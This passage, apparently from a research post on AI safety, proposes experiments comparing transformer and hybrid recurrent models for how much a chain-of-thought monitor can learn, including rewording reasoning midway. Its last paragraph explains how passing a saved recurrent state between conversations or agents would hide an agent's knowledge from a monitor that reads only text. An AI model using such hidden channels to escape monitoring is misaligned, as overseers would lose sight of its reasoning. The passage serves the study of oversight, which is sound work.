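A direct test of hybrids would need a comparison like the one by Engels and colleagues, with a transformer and a hybrid that are as alike as possible. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are one option, but the converted models from Chattopadhyay and colleagues would give a cleaner comparison because each hybrid started from the transformer's own weights. Researchers could first prevent both models from writing anything and measure how many dependent steps they can still do. Then they could let both reason in text and measure how much a monitor learns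 from it. If the hybrid did better only on tasks like the cup game, that would support the theory about linear updates.

Researchers could also reword the chain of thought halfway through and let the model continue from the new version. In a hybrid, they would have to recompute the recurrent state from the reworded text, because the old state would still reflect the original wording. If the answers got much worse, the model was probably relying on something in the original text that a human reader would miss.

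A developer could save a recurrent state after one conversation and load it in another, or pass it from one agent to the next instead of a written summary. A monitor that reads only the second conversation would then have no record of what the agent already knew, unless the developer also kept the text that produced the state. Measuring depth would barely reveal this problem, because for linear layers, loading the state is equivalent to continuing the same text and adds little depth.
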